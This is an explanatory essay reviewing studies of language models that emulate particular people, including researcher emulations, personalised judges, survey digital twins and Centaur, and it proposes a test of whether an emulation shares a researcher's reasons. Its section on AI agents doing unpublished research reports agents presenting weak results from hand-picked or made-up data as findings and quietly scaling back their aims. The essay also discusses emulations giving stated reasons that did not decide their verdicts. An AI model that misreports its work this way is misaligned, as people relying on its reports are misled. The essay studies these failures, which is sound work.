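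Even a perfect result would have shown only a match with the reasoning that scientists state in their introductions. Scientists usually write introductions after they know how the work turned out, and colleagues and reviewers help revise them. An introduction to one of Ruth's papers might present the worst-case argument as her starting point even if she had found it last. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider introductions a realistic approximation of how a person thinks.

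### Why training on papers mostly changed the wording

Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on the researchers' papers. In one version, they trained a separate copy for each researcher. In the other, they trained a single copy on everyone's papers and put a profile of the author at the start of each example. The table gives the results for Qwen-3 8B. Word overlap measures how many words an answer shares with the real paper, on a scale from 0 to 100.

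| Method | Word overlap | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers in the prompt | 22.1 | 3.56 |
| Trained on one researcher | 23.4 | 3.55 |
| Trained on all researchers | 27.2 | 2.87 |
| Rewritten to fit a profile | 20.9 | 3.97 |

Training on one researcher barely changed either measure. Training on all the researchers brought the wording closer to the real papers but lowered consistency below the model's level with no papers. Llama 3.1 showed a similar pattern, with a smaller loss of consistency.

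This is partly because such training rewards a model for predicting each successive word of a paper, and most of the words in an introduction follow from the conventions of the field. The decision to treat teaching as a problem of understanding the student may affect only a few of them. A model can therefore reduce its errors much more by writing like a paper than by choosing ideas as the author would. Gu and colleagues also had only about 19 papers per researcher and kept some back for the test, so a model had little chance to learn what stays the same when a person changes topic. They add that pooling many researchers averages out the habits that distinguish each one.

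Different kinds of text may also score well on the two measures. GPT-5.1 had the highest consistency scores of any model tested but the lowest word overlap, at about 9.5. A model that learns to write like a real introduction could increase its word overlap but lose detail that GPT-5-nano would have scored highly.

Prompting did better than training. In the table's last row, the model drafted an answer, looked up details in the researcher's older papers, and rewrote the draft to fit a profile of the person's premises, strategy, logic, vocabulary and dislikes. GPT-5-nano scored the answers on those same five things, so part of the gain may come from tailoring the answers to the scoring criteria. Still, a short, accurate description of how Ruth thinks might help her emulation more than further training on her archive.

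### Judges modelled on one expert

Experts often disagree, so an emulation that matches the average expert may not match any particular expert. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had experts score 307 product ideas that AI systems had derived from patents. The experts rated six qualities, such as technical validity and market size, and their agreement on exact scores was often no better than chance. Language models then predicted each expert's scores from up to nine scored examples. The predictions were usually closer when that expert had scored the examples than when other experts had.

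Part of the advantage came from learning how strict each expert was. One idea applied a patented method for customising software to electronic medical records. The expert and the personalised judge both gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, while the judge that had seen other experts' scores gave it 4. The two judges described the idea in similar terms, as a plausible extension, but they set different thresholds for calling it innovative.

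Strictness does not fully explain why the personalised judges matched the experts better. Hirota and colleagues also compared the ideas that each expert and each judge placed above their own median, which largely removes differences in strictness. The personalised judges still matched the experts better than the other judges did on five of the six qualities. For technical validity, the overlap between the experts' and judges' sets of ideas was 0.71 for the personalised judges and 0.59 for the others, where 1 means identical sets.

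Hirota and colleagues tested whether the personalised judges had also captured the experts' reasoning by comparing the short reasons the judges wrote. Judges gave more similar reasons when their experts agreed more in their scores, with a correlation of 0.31. There was almost no such relationship without personalised examples. The researchers conclude that the personalised judges capture how each expert evaluates ideas, as well as the scores.

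That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Models wrote all the reasons, and the study did not compare any judge's reasons with the expert's own. The judges also had to give the score before the reason, so most of them could have picked a score to suit the expert and then justified it. Two judges that gave similar scores would then tend to write similar reasons, even if the experts they emulated had quite different ones.

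### Digital twins and the typical person

In survey research, a *digital twin* is an emulation of an individual respondent, usually a language model given the person's earlier answers or writing. Twins can reach an accuracy of around 70%, but a twin can do so without any information about the person.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a widely used collection of survey answers from over 2,000 people, scores a twin, or emulation of one person, by comparing its answers with that person's. On a yes-or-no question, a twin is accurate if it gives the person's answer. On a numerical question, accuracy falls with distance, so a prediction that is off by a quarter of the scale is 75% accurate. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and the prediction is 3 for everyone. Accuracy is then 100% for people who answered 3, 75% for those who answered 2 or 4, and 50% for those who answered 1 or 5, for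 an average of 70%.

A twin can also do well by always giving the ideal answer. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their twins on a questionnaire about how they handle information. The overall correlation was 0.46, so the twins had picked up something about individuals. But on one question about behaviour, 99.8% of the twins chose the answer that the questionnaire treats as best, compared with 71.5% of the people. A program that always chose that answer would agree with 71.5% of the people on that question while treating them all alike.

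In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used six language models to build twins of the people in Twin-2K-500 and tested the twins on 17 tasks. Average accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, depending on the model, compared with 71.72% in the original study. But the correlation between the twins' and the people's answers to a given question, which depends on telling people apart, was mostly below 0.30. On about half of the tasks, it was within the range of their random baseline. The twins' answers were too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones.

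The twins also made fewer of the mistakes people make. One scenario tests whether people mind harm from acting more than harm from doing nothing. About 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine in this scenario, compared with between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins for the five models whose figures Zhang and Ma give. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 known effects of this kind that could appear in the human data. A model trained to be sensible might likewise leave out Ruth's leniency towards colleagues and predict her verdicts less well as a result.

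A simple way to measure how much information about a person improves a digital twin's answers is to compare them with the same model's answers without that information. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They had four older models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each of 125 people would, with and without that person's Facebook posts. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them. Two much smaller models had an average error of 0.47 without the posts.

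GPT-4's average error also concealed large differences between people. With the posts, its error was about 1.1 for the quarter of people with the lowest openness scores and about 0.2 for the quarter with the highest. Half of the group scored 4.25 or more, so a habit of guessing high kept the error small for most people. A researcher with unusual views is more like the people at the edge of such a distribution than those in the middle, and Ruth's makers presumably want to emulate her because she notices things that a typical reviewer misses.

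Di Cursi and colleagues mainly compared the twins with a baseline of random draws from the scores in a large earlier survey, which gave an error of 0.68 for openness. That baseline is easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, its average error is about 1.41 times that of always guessing the mean.

When Zhang and Ma used twins to predict answers to personality questions, twins given only a person's most relevant earlier answers did nearly as well as twins given all the available information, and better than twins given only demographic facts such as age and sex. But when they built twins for a survey that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic, adding the date and current events hardly improved the predictions, although the models usually recognised this information. A twin may therefore describe a person's stable traits fairly well but fail to predict how that person would respond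 to something new.

### Centaur and the difference between choices and cognition

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to predict human behaviour across psychology, using more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. The model predicted people's choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had designed for each task.

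One of the experiments is a gambling game in which a player's first choice affects which second choice they get. Some players plan ahead, using what they know of how the choices are linked, while others tend to repeat whatever paid off. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines Centaur's results on this game. When Centaur played, it reproduced the human mix of strategies, from pure planning to pure repetition. When it predicted real players' choices, its average error was 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, so it typically gave the chosen option a probability of about 60% (e^−0.51), compared with 50% for a coin toss. Centaur therefore matched the population closely but individual choices only loosely, although some of the error must come from the players' own unpredictability.

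Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". On this view, better predictions do not bring psychologists closer to a theory of how people think. Pirolli also notes that the team first presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition, then weakened the claim in the final version of the paper.

Changing or removing the instructions that tell players what to do would test the objection. If new instructions tell players to pick the option that pays less, most people will switch, and a model that predicts them by understanding the task should predict the switch. A model that keeps predicting the usual choices has learned regularities in the choices themselves, much as BERT learned to rely on shared words. Good predictions without any instructions would be weaker evidence of this, because a player's last ten choices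 can help a lot in predicting the next one. Conjecture's cognitive emulations, which were supposed to be good at tasks for human reasons, would have to pass the test with changed instructions.

### AI systems on unpublished research

Two other projects grade AI systems on real research work. They measure research judgement rather than fidelity to a person, because nobody asked the systems to answer as a particular scientist would. They are still relevant because an emulation needs some research judgement to follow a researcher's reasoning on a new problem.

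For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. It could search the web, but the papers' findings were not online. The papers' authors reviewed the agent's write-ups as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

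The agents understood the questions, and the directions they proposed closely matched those of the original authors. But they tested their ideas on small data sets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats but kept the same design. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

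There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the results point to a gap in Gu and colleagues' benchmark, which grades only a proposed approach and solution. The agents might have done well on such a test, because they went wrong later, when they had to decide what counted as enough evidence. An emulation of Ruth might likewise raise the same first objection she would, then accept a reply she would find inadequate.

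The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades their work by the standards it applies to people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on such tasks. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its general index of AI capabilities.

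Reviewing a plan is a different job from carrying out a project, so a model that does poor research might still predict Ruth's verdicts well. A model could also become an excellent researcher but predict her verdicts poorly, because it rejects plans for good reasons that would never have occurred to her.

### A test that separates verdicts from reasons

None of these studies measures both whether an emulation reaches a person's conclusions on new questions and whether it reaches them for that person's reasons. A test of both could combine parts of several of these studies.

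A test of Ruth's emulation would need questions that its makers had not seen while building it. They could ask other researchers for unreleased plans, as Kirgis and colleagues did with papers, and finish building the emulation before anyone opens the plans. Some plans should cover topics missing from Ruth's archive. Some should also be plans on which her rule and likely shortcuts would lead to different conclusions, such as one that combines a flawless proof with a bad assumption. Ruth and the emulation would review the plans separately.

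Before giving a verdict, Ruth and the emulation would each list the considerations that matter, whether each one counts for or against the plan, and one change to the plan that would reverse the verdict. Listing these first makes it harder to invent reasons for a verdict afterward, though either could still have reached one privately before writing the list. Other people would then compare the lists without seeing the verdicts, since readers tend to be less critical of reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. If Ruth lists four considerations and the emulation lists five, with three in common, the lists contain six different considerations and the overlap is 3/6, or 50%.

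These lists are still stated reasons, so the testers should also make the changes that Ruth and the emulation named. Suppose both accept a plan for an isolated machine, and both say the decisive point is that the machine can send out only a single yes or no. The testers then rewrite the plan so that the machine can send whole documents. If Ruth now rejects the plan and the emulation still accepts it, that limit did not decide the emulation's original verdict, even though the emulation said it did.

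The scores need baselines, such as the same model without Ruth's archive and the same model with a different researcher's archive. If the emulation's list overlaps with Ruth's no more than the baselines' lists do, it has learned nothing distinctive about how she reasons. A human colleague who knows her work could also take the test.

The most important comparison is with Ruth herself, who would review the same plans again some months later, when she has forgotten most of the details. Twin-2K-500 similarly had participants answer some of the earlier questions a second time. If Ruth's two lists of considerations overlap by only 60%, a 50% overlap with the emulation's list is close to the best anyone could expect.

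An emulation can agree with Ruth's verdicts somewhat more often than she agrees with herself. Suppose she has a usual verdict on each plan and reaches it 90% of the time. Her two reviews of a plan then agree if both follow her usual verdict or both depart from it, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. An emulation that always gave her usual verdict would agree with any one of her reviews 90% of the time. Goldberg's models of clinicians benefited from consistency in a similar way. If Ruth agrees with herself at a rate R, and her lapses in the two reviews are independent, the highest expected agreement for any emulation is (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2.

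The test could also show whether reasoning agreement is worth measuring. The makers could build several emulations that match Ruth's archive equally well but differ in how far their considerations overlap with hers on familiar plans. If the emulations with more overlap also match more of her verdicts on the sealed plans, reasoning agreement has predicted a difference that the record of past verdicts could not. If they do no better, the makers can disregard her reasons, at least for plans of that kind.

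All this would take a lot of Ruth's time, which the emulation was meant to save. With 100 plans and an agreement of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. At an hour per review, reading those plans twice would take her 200 hours, not counting the altered versions. With 40 plans it would take 80 hours, but the margin would grow to about 12 points, too wide to tell a good emulation from a mediocre one.
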